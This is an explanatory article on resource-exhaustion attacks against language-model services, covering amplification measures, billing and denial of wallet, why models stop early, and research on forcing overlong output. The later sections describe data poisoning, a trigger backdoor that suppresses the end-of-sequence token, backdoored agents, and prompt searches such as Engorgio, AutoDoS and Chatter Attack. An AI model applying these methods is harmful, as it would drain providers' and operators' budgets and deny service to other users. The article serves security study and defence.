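For model services, amplification is the amount of work an attack causes the victim, relative to a stated baseline. Researchers use at least two baselines, so figures for the same attack can differ by a factor of 40 or more. Liu and colleagues report that ReasoningBomb's outputs contained 286.7 times as many tokens as its prompts on average, but only 6 to 7 times as many as the answers to normal queries.

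Suppose a model's normal answer has 3,000 tokens. One attack uses a 60-token prompt to get an 18,000-token answer, and another uses a 600-token prompt to get a 36,000-token answer.

Dividing the output's length by the input's gives 300 for the first attack and 60 for the second, which makes the first look five times as powerful. Dividing the output's length by that of the normal answer gives 6 and 12, which makes the second look twice as powerful. The second attack is clearly worse for the GPUs, because it makes them generate twice as many tokens.

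The ratio of output tokens to input tokens can also make legitimate use look like an attack. A 20-token question with a 1,000-token answer scores 50. An input flood of 32,000 tokens that produces 300 tokens of output scores less than 0.01, even though it can fill a large part of a GPU's memory. An attacker who halves the length of a prompt but gets the same amount of output doubles the score while slightly reducing the service's work.

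Liu and colleagues argue that a practical attack needs short prompts, partly by analogy with classic network attacks, but the analogy is weak. Small requests matter in a reflection attack because the attacker's bandwidth is scarce. On a model service that limits the number of requests, a few hundred more input tokens cost the attacker little or nothing. Under the paper's rule that cost follows total tokens, a longer prompt costs the provider slightly more if the answer stays the same. Short prompts leave more of the context window free for output, but the difference between 60 and 600 tokens hardly matters in a window of 32,000 or more.

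Comparing the output with a normal answer gives a better idea of the load on the service, if the researchers define "normal". An 18,000-token answer is 6 times as long as a 3,000-token solution to a maths problem, but 60 times as long as a 300-token chat reply. Gu and colleagues found that other studies of latency attacks report milliseconds, joules, arithmetic operations or video frames per second, and they warn that such results often can't be compared.

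Even a well-defined amplification factor isn't enough to predict whether a service will fail. If 1% of requests come from an attacker and each takes 6 times the normal work, total work rises by 5%. A service running at 30% of capacity rises to 31.5%, which probably affects nobody. A service at 97% rises to about 102%, and its queue grows for as long as the attack lasts. Gu and colleagues say more generally that the outcome also depends on spare capacity, existing limits and how many users share the resource.

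### Who pays

Unlike most classic DoS attackers, those who attack a model service sometimes have to pay the victim to use it, which changes who loses money.

**Billing per token** makes the attacker pay. Suppose a service charges $10 per million output tokens. An attacker who keeps 120 requests running at once, each producing a token every 0.03 seconds, generates 4,000 tokens a second and owes $144 an hour. If the price covers the provider's costs, the provider earns money from the attack, at least until other customers leave. Like the puzzles proposed for RSA decryption, billing burdens the sender in proportion to the work requested. It won't deter a well-funded attacker, and it doesn't protect against a software flaw that lets one cheap request crash a server.

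**Flat subscriptions** shift the cost to the provider because, as Liu and colleagues note, subscribers pay a largely fixed fee regardless of how much computation each query needs. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month and a million tokens cost the provider $2 to generate. One answer stream running continuously at the same speed would produce 2.9 million tokens a day and use up the fee in less than four days. Usage limits normally prevent this, but according to Liu and colleagues they mostly restrict the number of requests, not tokens. An attacker can therefore use the most computation per request by making the answer as long as possible.

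On a free tier, the provider pays the entire bill. The attacker's main expense is creating or buying accounts and keeping them from being closed.

Many companies build products on a model they rent from someone else. A shop might offer visitors a free chatbot and pay the model's provider for each token. An attacker who keeps the chatbot writing long answers runs up the shop's bill, even if every answer arrives promptly. OWASP calls this "denial of wallet".

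The shop can set a spending limit, but then the attacker can take the chatbot offline by using up the budget. At $10 per million output tokens, a monthly limit of $500 pays for 50 million tokens. That covers 125,000 ordinary answers of 400 tokens each, but only 2,500 answers of 20,000 tokens. The provider's GPUs may still have plenty of capacity when the budget runs out, and its other customers may notice nothing.

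**Stolen keys** let a thief use the model at the owner's expense, because an API key is a secret string that identifies the account to bill. The thief may only want free access and not intend to disrupt anything, but the owner may still be locked out once the thief has used up the account's quota.

| Attack | Resource used up | Volume needed | What the operator can see | Who pays for the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
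| Traffic flood | Network capacity | Very high | A surge in traffic | The victim |
| Complexity attack | Usually CPU time | Very low | High CPU use with ordinary traffic | The victim |
| Input flood | GPU time and memory, CPU time | Many requests, or fewer long ones | A surge in requests or input tokens | Attacker, provider, app operator or key owner |
| Overlong-output attack | GPU time and memory during decode | Few requests per GPU | Ordinary requests with unusually long answers | Attacker, provider, app operator or key owner |

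### How OWASP and NIST classify these attacks

OWASP's risk list for language-model applications has increasingly reflected the financial side of these attacks. In 2023, "Model Denial of Service" was fourth on the list. Four of its six examples involved the context window, including a stream of inputs too long to fit in it. The extra load from such a stream falls mainly on the CPU rather than the GPU, because serving software normally counts the tokens before prefill and rejects or shortens an input that is too long.

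The 2025 edition replaced the category with "Unbounded Consumption" and put it tenth. OWASP defined it as a weakness that lets users run "excessive and uncontrolled inferences", where an inference is one run of the model. It covers denial of service, denial of wallet, and model theft, in which someone collects enough answers to train a copy of the model. Quotas can help against all three, which is a practical reason to group them. But not every "unbounded consumption" incident is a DoS attack, because a thief copying a model needs the service to keep working.

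OWASP (2026) released the latest edition of its LLM Top 10 on August 3. "Unbounded Consumption" rose to sixth place, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an analysis by the security vendor Invicti. Invicti says the entry now centres on unequal costs and quotes its warning about "disproportionately expensive computation at negligible cost" to attackers, whether they use crafted prompts, stolen credentials or manipulated workflows. However, an attacker who is billed per token and has no stolen key may pay a substantial amount.

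Invicti reports that the new ranking gives three-quarters of the weight to a vote by practitioners and one-quarter to incident data. OWASP gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and could classify 6,639 of them. These databases record many flaws that nobody has exploited, so the category's rise isn't good evidence that attacks have become more common.

*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) connects the 2025 category to two long-established types of software weakness, uncontrolled resource consumption and excessive iteration. Excessive iteration describes an overlong answer well, because decode is a loop that runs once per token and may continue far longer than intended.

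NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goal. For generative AI, it lists "increased computation" under availability, alongside attacks that don't exhaust anything. For example, hidden instructions in a web page could forbid a chatbot from using its search tool. The chatbot would still respond promptly, but it couldn't search. Hidden instructions could also give the model a time-consuming task to finish before it answers, making the user wait.

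NIST's taxonomy leaves attacks on the platforms that run AI systems to traditional cybersecurity. Traffic floods and most of the vLLM flaws clearly belong in traditional cybersecurity, while a prompt designed to prolong an answer belongs in NIST's taxonomy. Input floods fall somewhere in between, because an attacker can carry one out with ordinary text and no knowledge of machine learning, as in an HTTP flood, but much of the damage comes from the model's prefill.

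## Why does a model told to repeat a word forever usually stop early?

The simplest overlong-output attack is to ask, in plain words, for a huge amount of text. Gao, Pang and colleagues tried this on seven models in *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models* (2024), and it mostly failed. They used five kinds of request: repeating a word or phrase, extending a sequence by a recursive rule, counting, writing a long article, and reproducing the source code of well-known software. They wrote five versions of each kind and set each version at 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 units (repetitions, terms, numbers, words or lines), for a total of 125 requests.

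The output cap was the highest each commercial service allowed, from 4,096 tokens for GPT-3.5 to 16,384 for GPT-4o, and 16,384 for the open models. The table shows the average answer length in tokens across the five requested lengths.

| Model | Repetition | Recursion | Counting | Long article | Source code | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 403 | 485 | 57 | 1,209 | 68 | 444 |
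| GPT-4o mini | 609 | 419 | 118 | 1,379 | 99 | 525 |
| GPT-4 | 11 | 787 | 16 | 1,066 | 1,118 | 599 |
| GPT-3.5 | 58 | 466 | 3,877 | 1,048 | 88 | 1,107 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3,148 | 339 | 3,399 | 1,800 | 472 | 1,831 |
| Llama-3-8B | 534 | 352 | 2,116 | 1,254 | 395 | 930 |
| Mistral Large | 473 | 462 | 417 | 1,398 | 1,141 | 778 |

Every model averaged fewer than 2,000 tokens of output overall. Gao and colleagues say most models either refused or couldn't write as much as they were asked to.

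The results for long articles suggest a real limit on length. GPT-4o wrote an average of 1,129 tokens, or roughly 850 words, when asked for 1,000 words, and only 7% more (1,208 tokens) when asked for 16,000 words.

Many of the other short answers need a different explanation, since the same models wrote much longer articles. Counting to 1,000 takes at least 1,000 tokens, but GPT-4o used 88, so it must have abbreviated the list or declined. GPT-4 averaged 11 tokens on the repetition task, which is enough for little more than a short refusal.

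Two of the older models often kept going. GPT-3.5 averaged exactly 4,096 tokens on every counting request except the smallest, so all those answers reached the output cap. Llama-2-7B averaged more than 3,000 tokens on repeating and counting requests, close to the 4,096 it was built to handle.

### How fine-tuning teaches a model when to stop

Gao and colleagues attribute the short outputs to supervised fine-tuning. In their account, a model rarely writes anything longer than the longest answers in its fine-tuning examples.

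Each example answer ends with the EOS token, and training raises the probability of every token in the answer, given the text before it. The model therefore learns how likely an answer is to end soon after reaching a given length. If no answer in the training set is over 500 words, every answer that reaches 450 words ends within the next 50, so the model learns that EOS is likely at that length. The model may have processed whole books in its earlier training, but those weren't answers to requests.

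Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had tested this idea two months earlier in *LongWriter*. They first asked eight models for texts of 1,000 to 30,000 words, and none wrote much more than 2,000. No answer reached the output cap. When they asked for more than 10,000 words, the average answer got shorter because the models refused more often.

They then fine-tuned the same raw model, GLM-4-9B, on three versions of a set of 180,000 chat examples, which left out answers longer than 500, 1,000 and 2,000 words respectively. The resulting models wrote at most about 600, 900 and 1,800 words.

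The 500-word version had 28% fewer examples, so its model may also have done worse because it had less training data. The other two versions differed by only about 3,400 examples, less than 2% of the set, but adding those examples doubled the longest output. Only about 180 of the 180,000 original answers were longer than 2,000 words, which is consistent with the ceiling that Bai and colleagues had found in other companies' models. They add that developers often train new models on answers written by existing ones, which can give the new models the same limit.

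Bai and colleagues raised the limit by adding 6,000 answers of 2,000 to 32,000 words to the training data, and the resulting models could write between 10,000 and 20,000 words. To produce the long answers, they had GPT-4o plan a text and then write it one paragraph at a time. GPT-4o could write about 20,000 coherent words this way without retraining, although it stopped at about 2,000 when asked for the whole text at once. The limit therefore comes from when the model ends an answer rather than from how much coherent text it can write.

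Long examples don't always help, however. Bai and colleagues also took 6,000 long texts from web pages and similar sources and had a model invent a request to go with each. Training on these pairs didn't make the model's answers longer. When asked for 4,000 words or more, it still wrote less than a third of the requested length. Bai and colleagues blame messy source texts and invented requests that didn't resemble real ones. If they are right, a model learns how long an answer to a particular kind of request should be, and the longest text in the training set matters less.

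Gao and colleagues' own test points the same way. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on ten examples, the minimum OpenAI accepted. Nine were ordinary, and one was a long repetitive answer to a request for repetition. When they made that one example longer, the model's answers to repetition requests grew longer too. Its answers to the other four kinds of request did not change. (Their paper goes on to build attacks on this finding.)

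This shows that a single example can raise the limit for one kind of request. It doesn't prove that a lack of long examples caused GPT-4o's original limit, because only OpenAI knows what was in the model's first round of fine-tuning. The GLM-4-9B experiment is better evidence of the cause because Bai and colleagues controlled the whole set of examples.

### How small the chance of stopping has to be

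A simple calculation shows how hard it is to get a very long answer from a model that normally writes short ones. Suppose the model has the same chance *p* of choosing the EOS token at every step. The chance that an answer is still running after *n* tokens is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ,

and the mean length is 1/*p*.

| Chance of stopping at each token | Mean length (tokens) | Answers passing 2,000 tokens | Answers reaching 16,384 tokens |
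|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 500 | 1.8% | 6 in a million billion |
| 0.05% | 2,000 | 37% | 0.03% |
| 0.006% | 16,384 | 89% | 37% |

If a model has a 0.2% chance of stopping at each token, a service that gives a billion answers a day would produce a 16,384-token answer about once every 480 years. For answers to average 16,384 tokens, that chance would have to fall to about 0.006%, and most answers would still be shorter than the average. If the service also capped output at 16,384 tokens, the measured average would be only about 10,400, because the cap would cut off the longest answers.

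A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, will eventually stop writing if the software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) proves that this happens with probability 1. For any given model, the probability of the end-of-sequence (EOS) token can't fall below a fixed minimum above zero, so the chance that the output continues shrinks toward zero as it gets longer. The proof doesn't show how soon the output will end, and the minimum may be so small that the end lies far beyond any output cap. Many services also discard the least likely tokens before choosing, which can rule out EOS for as long as it remains unlikely.

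The chance of stopping changes from one token to the next. It is close to zero in the middle of a sentence and much higher after a concluding paragraph. If the model has learned a length limit, the chance also rises as the answer approaches the length of the longest training examples.

When asked for 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 repetitions, GPT-4o mini gave answers averaging 614, 615, 615 and 610 tokens, with only five answers behind each average. If the model had a constant chance of stopping at each token, averages of so few answers would typically differ by a few hundred tokens. Something was ending the repetition at nearly the same point every time, and it could have been the model or OpenAI's software around it.

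### What happens inside a repetition

Repetition can also make stopping less likely. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that the probability a model assigned to a sentence rose with almost every repetition of that sentence. The effect was weaker for sentences made of random tokens, but in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) even their probability rose from near zero to near one.

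As the next word of the loop approaches certainty, less and less probability is left for the end-of-sequence (EOS) token. If the chance of stopping at each token starts at 0.2% and halves every 100 tokens, about a quarter of the answers will end by themselves, nearly all within the first thousand tokens. The rest will run until they hit the output cap. If the chance stayed at 0.2%, almost none would reach the cap.

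The loop can also break because models told to repeat a single word often drift into unrelated text. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) traced the cause in Meta's Llama-2. Language models normally give a lot of attention to the first token of a text, whatever it is, which seems to help them write fluently. In Llama-2, the first attention layer marks the opening token. A neuron in a later layer then greatly enlarges some of the numbers that represent the marked token, which draws attention to it in the layers that follow.

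The first layer identifies the opening token partly by the absence of different tokens before it. After hundreds of repetitions, the original instruction has almost no influence on the layer's output, and the latest copy of the word looks much like an opening token. The layer marks it as one, so the repeated words attract attention that should go elsewhere, and the model stops repeating the word. When Yona and colleagues switched off the neurons responsible, the abnormally large numbers shrank. They found similar patterns in Llama-1, Llama-3 and Mistral.

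Once the model leaves the loop, it writes ordinary text and is as likely to stop as usual. So self-reinforcement prolongs a repetition, while the attention fault tends to cut it short. The balance between these effects presumably varies by model, which may partly explain why Llama-2-7B went on for 3,000 tokens while newer models stopped after about 500.

### Telling a length limit from a refusal or a cap

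A model's output can be shorter than requested because of the learned length limit, a refusal or the output cap. An answer that hits the cap breaks off at exactly the maximum number of tokens, often mid-sentence. An answer that stops at the learned limit has a proper ending but is much shorter than requested. In a refusal, the model says it won't or can't do the task, or offers a small part of it instead.

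*LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate these causes in 26 models. It asked each model for at least 32,768 words, or about as many as its output cap allowed if that was fewer. Only seven models, all from the Claude and Qwen families, consistently reached the target, even counting only each model's longest tenth of answers. Of the models that fell short, the cap stopped only Gemini 2.0 Flash and some Qwen models. The others stopped well before reaching it.

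Refusals and deliberately shortened answers became much more common when the request exceeded 4,096 words. At 8,192 words they made up more than 10% of answers on average. Zhang and colleagues also saw refusals from a raw model that had not had safety training, so some of this behaviour must come from the text models first learn from.

The models' estimates of how many words they had written were also inaccurate. The estimates tended to be too low for short answers and too high for long ones. One model, GLM-4-9B-Chat, just repeated the number in the request. Overestimating its word count may lead a model to end a long answer early.

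Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether models could write long texts that people might use, so they discarded outputs with repeated content. Their figures may therefore understate how much text a request can get a model to produce.

A refusal doesn't always save much computation either. In *BenchOverflow*, Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid (2026) found that several models would say a task was too long, offer a short version and then write thousands of tokens, especially when the request named a very large target.

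### Do newer models still stop early?

Models can now write more before stopping than older ones could. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, had 16 models write briefs with a limit of 3,000 words and cut off anything beyond it. Before the cut, 15 of the 16 averaged more than 2,000 words. DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 4,701, and its longest brief ran to 8,141. The task didn't call for as much text as possible, so the models' real limits are probably higher.

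The change also shows up between generations of models from the same company. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) asked several OpenAI models for very long texts in 20 parts. For essays, GPT-4o mini wrote about 28,000 characters in total and GPT-5 wrote about 313,000, or 11 times as much. At roughly four characters to a token, GPT-5's essays come to about 78,000 tokens, well under half of the 200,000 requested.

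Developers have good reason to raise the limit. Bai and colleagues found that over 1% of the prompts in a public log of ChatGPT conversations asked for more than 2,000 words. Developers can fine-tune a model on longer examples, but *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) got better results with reinforcement learning, rewarding a model for good long texts without showing it any. Developers also train reasoning models to work through problems at length before they answer. The longest fine-tuning example is therefore a poorer guide to a model's limit than it was in 2024.

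Older and smaller models still stop early. In *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, for documents of 100 sections. GPT-4o mini wrote seven sections on average, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote two. They ran each request five times, and length could vary widely between runs. GPT-4o mini's answers averaged 959 words, with a standard deviation of 326. An attacker therefore can't count on a repeated request producing the same amount of work each time.

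Output caps have risen even faster than the length of typical answers. *SnowballCost* (Feng, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives a cap of 128,000 tokens for both GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5, about 31 times GPT-3.5's. In the public chat data the paper used, 99% of answers were under about 5,000 tokens. An ordinary answer therefore leaves nearly all of the cap unused, and a request that got past the learned limit could use far more computation than it could in 2024.

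In *BenchOverflow*, Feiglin and colleagues at the AI-security company DeepKeep looked for plain requests that make models write at length. They wrote nine kinds of request and sent 100 of each, four times over, to nine models, including GPT-5, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All nine models wrote much more than they did for ordinary chat questions, and some kinds of request often took them to the researchers' 5,000-token cap. The most effective kinds named a very large target or asked for text that breaks into unusually many tokens.

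Requests to write without end reached the cap less reliably, although Feiglin and colleagues classed only 1% to 10% of the answers as refusals, depending on the model. They classed 45% to 93% as refusals when the request was to list every member of a vast category. So a current model told to go on forever usually stops because it has brought the text to an end, and refusal accounts for only a small share of cases.

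GPT-5 averaged 1,933 tokens on the ordinary chat questions alone, more than four times as many as GPT-4o wrote when Gao and colleagues asked it for enormous outputs. The comparison probably overstates how much GPT-5 wrote, because OpenAI counts hidden reasoning as output, and some of those tokens may never have appeared in the answer.

The 5,000-token cap also limits what *BenchOverflow* can show. The cap is about 3,750 words, which is shorter than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average planning brief. An answer that reached it might have ended 100 tokens later or continued to 128,000. The experiment shows that plain requests can push current models well past the averages of 2024, but not where the new limit is.

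Instructions can also shorten answers. When Feiglin and colleagues added a one-sentence reminder to be concise, answers to most of the long requests became shorter, though the token-heavy ones changed less. On ordinary questions, GPT-5's answers shrank by 29% with no loss of quality. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers shrank by 92%, but the share that fully answered the question fell from 93% to 55%.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *NaturalSloth*, reached a similar conclusion with a larger collection of requests for impractical and pointless tasks. They started from examples written by people and used several cooperating AI agents to produce more. Across a wide range of commercial and open models, harmless-looking instructions often caused excessive output without the odd strings of characters that earlier attacks had relied on. Adding jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to do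 what it would normally refuse, increased the effect, which suggests that refusals had kept some answers shorter.

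## How have researchers made models write past their usual length?

If fine-tuning teaches a model when to end an answer, an attacker can either tamper with that training or search for text that makes a finished model keep writing. Tampering requires access to the training data or to the model before other people use it. Most searches require a copy of the model's weights (its parameters), though some need only permission to send requests. Gu and colleagues treat poisoned data and crafted prompts as two ways to deliver the same attack, since both add steps to the decode stage.

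### One bad example in ten

In the ten-example experiment described earlier, a longer repetitive answer in the training set led to longer repetitions. To turn this into an attack, Gao and colleagues made that one bad answer as long as the output cap, 16,384 tokens. They uploaded it with nine ordinary examples to OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where customers can train their own copy of a model. The bad example cost them less than $1.

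The researchers then sent the poisoned copy of GPT-4o 100 requests to repeat something, and every answer ran to 16,384 tokens. Answers from a copy trained on ten ordinary examples averaged 489 tokens. For GPT-4o mini, the average rose from 584 to 16,384.

The poisoned copy of GPT-4o seemed normal on everyday questions. GPT-4 graded its answers to two standard sets of questions at 9.4 and 9.3 out of 10, the same scores as the clean copy, and the answers were about as long as before.

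The poisoned models repeated whatever the request named, but they ignored the requested number of repetitions and always continued to the cap, apparently because they had learned that a repetition doesn't end.

Other kinds of bad example worked less well. After training on one counting example, GPT-4o mini reached the cap on that same request, but sometimes stopped early when the number changed. With one bad example of a long article, it wrote only 1,433 tokens on average, even for the training request, and with one of source code it wrote 157. When three or five of the ten examples were bad, counting and recursive sequences reached the cap, but articles and code still fell short. Regular patterns are easier to extend because the model can apply the same rule indefinitely, whereas an article constantly needs new material.

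Fine-tuning through OpenAI's service changes only the customer's own copy of GPT-4o, so it doesn't lengthen the responses other users get. Gao and colleagues describe an attacker who offers the poisoned copy through OpenAI's GPT Store and then sends it repetition requests. A company that fine-tunes on text from outsiders, such as customers' chats, seems a more plausible victim. But its training set would probably hold thousands of examples, and the GPT-4o experiments didn't test proportions below one bad example in ten.

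### A hidden trigger in a published model

Someone who publishes a model for others to download controls the training method as well as the data. Gao and colleagues used this extra control to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger was a short, ordinary phrase that an attacker could add to any question.

Researchers tested four open models and poisoned 1% of the training examples. Deleting the end-of-sequence (EOS) token from otherwise normal answers had almost no effect on Llama-2-7B, which still wrote about 135 tokens when the trigger was present. Replacing the answers with short repetitive, recursive or counting patterns that had no EOS token raised the average output to between 3,900 and 4,500 tokens.

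Those patterns could be very short. Repetitions of about five tokens were enough for the full effect, and the other two patterns needed about 20. If a model's training examples show a pattern that never ends, it can write thousands of tokens without having seen a long example of that kind. The longest training answer is therefore not the only thing that sets the learned length limit.

The strongest version changed the training goal itself. Training adjusts a model to make a number called the loss as small as possible, and the usual loss is small when the model predicts the example text well. For the poisoned examples, Gao and colleagues used

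usual loss + *λ* × average of log *p*(EOS),

where *p*(EOS) is the probability of the EOS token at each position and *λ* sets the weight of the added term. The logarithm of a probability becomes more negative as the probability shrinks, so training can always reduce this loss by making EOS less likely. Penalising it at every position avoids having to guess where the model would have stopped.

With the trigger present, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B wrote 16,384 tokens every time. Llama-3-8B averaged 15,566 tokens and Llama-2-13B averaged 13,658. If the chance of stopping is the same at every token, as in the previous section's model, it must be about 6 in 10 million for 99% of answers to reach 16,384 tokens. That is a hundredth of the chance that gives a mean length of 16,384 tokens.

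Without the trigger, the poisoned Llama-2-7B's answers to one of the question sets averaged 133 tokens, compared with 129 for a clean model, and scored the same for quality. Keeping normal answers this close to a clean model's required the usual training loss. When Gao and colleagues left it out for the poisoned examples, normal answers doubled in length and their quality fell slightly. Using too many poisoned examples also made the attack easier to notice. When they made up 10% of the training set, normal answers were about three times their usual length. At 0.1%, normal answers hardly changed and the trigger still produced 16,384 tokens.

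This attack works only if someone downloads the backdoored model and runs it as a service, and the operator's output cap still applies. Gao and colleagues did not test whether further fine-tuning or safety training by the operator would remove the backdoor.

They also poisoned agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using software tools. When the trigger appeared, coding agents wrote a program with an endless loop in every test. Agents working in an operating system issued a command that does nothing for a very long time in 90% to 100% of tests, and shopping agents kept trying to buy a product whose purchase button didn't work in 97% to 100%. The last two attacks required poisoning a much larger share of the training examples, 20%. These failures hardly depend on long output. An agent generates no tokens while it waits for a command to finish, so an output cap wouldn't help, but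 a time limit on commands would.

### Searching with a copy of the model

A prompt search leaves the model unchanged. The most direct methods are "white-box", meaning the attacker has the weights and can calculate how each change to the prompt affects the model's predictions. Anyone can do this with an open model, but only OpenAI has the weights for GPT-4o.

The idea goes back to "sponge examples", inputs that Ilia Shumailov and others designed in 2021 to make a model use as much energy and time as possible. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble On*, explain that these inputs packed more tokens into a sentence, which took the translation models of the time more computation to process. One part of those models read the input, and another used the first part's output to write the translation, through a step called cross-attention that most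 chatbots today don't have.

When Dong and colleagues tried sponge examples on newer open models, the results were uneven. With total length capped at 1,024 tokens, Vicuna's average rose from 313 tokens to 600, but Samantha's fell from 232 to 155. (Both are early chat models based on Llama.)

In *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything*, Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024) tried to lengthen a model's output by searching for a prompt that would make the chat version of Llama-2-7B begin its answer with the same greeting 24 times. Their program started with arbitrary tokens. At each of hundreds or thousands of steps, it used the model's weights to estimate which replacements would make that opening more likely, tested a batch of them and kept the best. The resulting prompt was a jumble of words.

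Answers to the attack prompt averaged 6,019 tokens, while normal answers averaged 128 and ran to 178 at most. When the software always chose the most probable token instead of picking at random, the average for the attack prompt rose to 14,613. Geiping and colleagues say a stricter limit on output would have been the better implementation.

The model soon stopped repeating greetings and filled the rest of those thousands of tokens with gibberish, which also failed to end. Part of the reason may be that Llama-2 was built to handle only 4,096 tokens. Another likely reason is that fine-tuning had taught the model to end answers, and the gibberish no longer looked like an answer.

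Engorgio, a method by Dong and colleagues, searches for a prompt that makes the end-of-sequence (EOS) token improbable at every position. Nobody knows in advance what the model will write, so the program works on a guess at the whole text, prompt and answer together. The guess is a set of probabilities for the token at each position, and the program adjusts them all at once. The program also tries to keep the guessed text close to what the model would predict, so that the prompt is more likely to lead to the guessed answer. At the end, it keeps the opening tokens as the prompt and discards the rest.

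Researchers tested 13 open models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters and reported outputs roughly 2 to 13 times longer than normal. Seven of the models had been through supervised fine-tuning, and the attack pushed the outputs of most of these close to the length limit. Koala's average output rose from 358 tokens to the limit of 1,024, and Vicuna's rose from 313 to 789.

The six raw models left less room to lengthen their output because they had never learned to end an answer. The raw Llama-2-7B already averaged 819 of the 1,024 tokens on normal inputs. Engorgio made it write all 1,024 every time, which is only 1.25 times as long.

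### Searching without the weights

"Black-box" methods require only sending text to the model and reading its output, so attackers can use them against commercial services.

*Crabs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) presents AutoDoS, an attack that produces readable requests. A helper model splits an ordinary question into many sub-questions, removes overlaps and adds detail to each. Another model then revises the accompanying instructions over several rounds until the target answers nearly all of the sub-questions. The prompt also understates how long the answer should be, because some models refuse requests for enormous outputs or shorten their answers.

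AutoDoS gets a long answer by asking the model a great many questions. The model ends its answer when it has dealt with all of them, so the attack doesn't need to manipulate the EOS token. AutoDoS does in a single answer roughly what Bai and colleagues did by having GPT-4o write one paragraph at a time.

The tests covered 11 models from six families, including GPT-4o, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek. Outputs were over 2,000% longer than answers to ordinary questions and reached the maximum length. GPT-4o mini wrote 16,384 tokens. The same paper also tested GPT-4o mini with the five kinds of plain request from Gao and colleagues' study. Repetition produced the longest outputs, averaging 3,395 tokens, but Gao and colleagues had measured only 609 for repetition on the same model. Different wording or a different version of the model could explain the gap, so small differences between attacks from separate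 papers mean little.

*Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (December 2025) compares two black-box methods. Both assume that the attacker knows how the model splits text into tokens. EOGen searches for prompts of a few English words by repeatedly keeping those that produce the longest outputs, combining parts of them and changing some words at random. RL-GOAL trains a small neural network to write the prompts, rewarding it when they produce long outputs.

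The benchmark's Over-Generation Factor is the number of output tokens divided by the model's context window. On Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model with a window of 4,096 tokens, EOGen averaged 1.39 and RL-GOAL averaged 2.70. RL-GOAL's outputs reached the 16,384-token cap in 46% of trials. RL-GOAL's network had been trained against a different model, the raw version of Llama-2-7B, so its prompts carried over well. The chat version of Llama-2-13B was largely resistant, with a factor of 0.50 and no output that reached the cap.

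The ranking changes when each model is compared with its own normal output. The attack raised Phi-3-mini's average output from 2,687 tokens to 11,061, a factor of 4.1, and that of Llama-2-13B's chat version from 369 to 2,055, a factor of 5.6. By that measure, the attack affected the "resistant" Llama model more, although Phi-3-mini still used far more computation.

An Over-Generation Factor above 1 also requires software that lets a model write past its context window. Phi-3-mini scored 2.70, but it could not have scored above 1 on a service that enforces the window.

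EOGen's search did little or no better than the benchmark's control, prompts made of a few random words, on two of its three targets. Both were raw models. EOGen scored 0.49 on DeepSeek-Coder, against 0.50 for random words, and 0.47 on Llama-2-7B, against 0.42. A raw model given a few disconnected words has no question to finish answering, so it may ramble whatever the words are. On Phi-3-mini, which has been fine-tuned to follow instructions, EOGen did clearly better than random words, scoring 1.39 against 0.51. But a plain request to babble forever scored 0.96 on the same model, and EOGen's score fell to 0.74 when its prompts were added to the end of ordinary instructions.

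### Why blocking the EOS token is unreliable

An attack on the EOS token has to keep working for thousands of steps, and the search can't examine every text the model might write. Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Chatter Attack*, point out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. The software also usually picks tokens at random, so the same prompt gives a different answer each time. One unexpected token can lead the model away from the text the attack was designed for.

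If the model has a 99% chance at each step of writing the token the search expected, its output will match the expected text for 24 tokens about 79% of the time, but for 1,000 tokens only about once in 23,000 attempts. The attacker doesn't need that exact text, since any output without an EOS token will do. But the search has made EOS improbable only in the texts it considered, and the effect may not extend to others.

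Dong and colleagues found that their prompts produced maximum-length outputs far less often when the model chose its words more randomly. Temperature is a setting that controls how often a model picks a token other than the most probable one. At a temperature of 0.1, where it rarely does, 98% of StableLM's outputs reached the length limit. At 0.7, only 33% did, and the average length halved. For Samantha, the share fell from 90% to 24%. Outputs tended to be either very short or close to the maximum, because the model sometimes replied briefly that it hadn't understood the odd prompt.

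At a temperature of 0.7, putting a plain request for a long answer before the prompt raised the share of StableLM's outputs that reached the length limit from 33% to 83%. Many services let API customers choose the temperature, so an attacker could also set it low, though users of ordinary chat apps usually can't.

Geiping and colleagues' repetition target avoids part of this problem. The search has to control only the opening of the answer, and if that works, the model tends to continue by itself. They considered several goals, including suppressing EOS, and found repetition the most effective. Still, the opening is fairly long, at 24 greetings, and a single wrong token can spoil it. When Miao and colleagues repeated the attack on a small reasoning model, answers to school maths problems averaged 1,159 tokens (with a margin of error of ±639) instead of 424. With Engorgio, they averaged 569.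 Neither method was designed for reasoning models, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to both.

### Making a model doubt itself

Chatter Attack uses a much shorter opening. It searches for a prompt that makes the model begin with a brief phrase expressing doubt or a change of plan. Reasoning models already write such phrases when they check their work, so this target is easier to reach than a string of greetings. Starting with such a phrase also tends to lead to more checking.

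A phrase at the start can lose its influence thousands of tokens later. Miao and colleagues found that after words such as "wait" and "however", where the model often reconsiders, it attended less to the opening phrase in failed attacks than in successful ones. They therefore added a goal that increases this attention and another that keeps the model's predictions uncertain, since predictions normally become more certain as the reasoning nears an answer.

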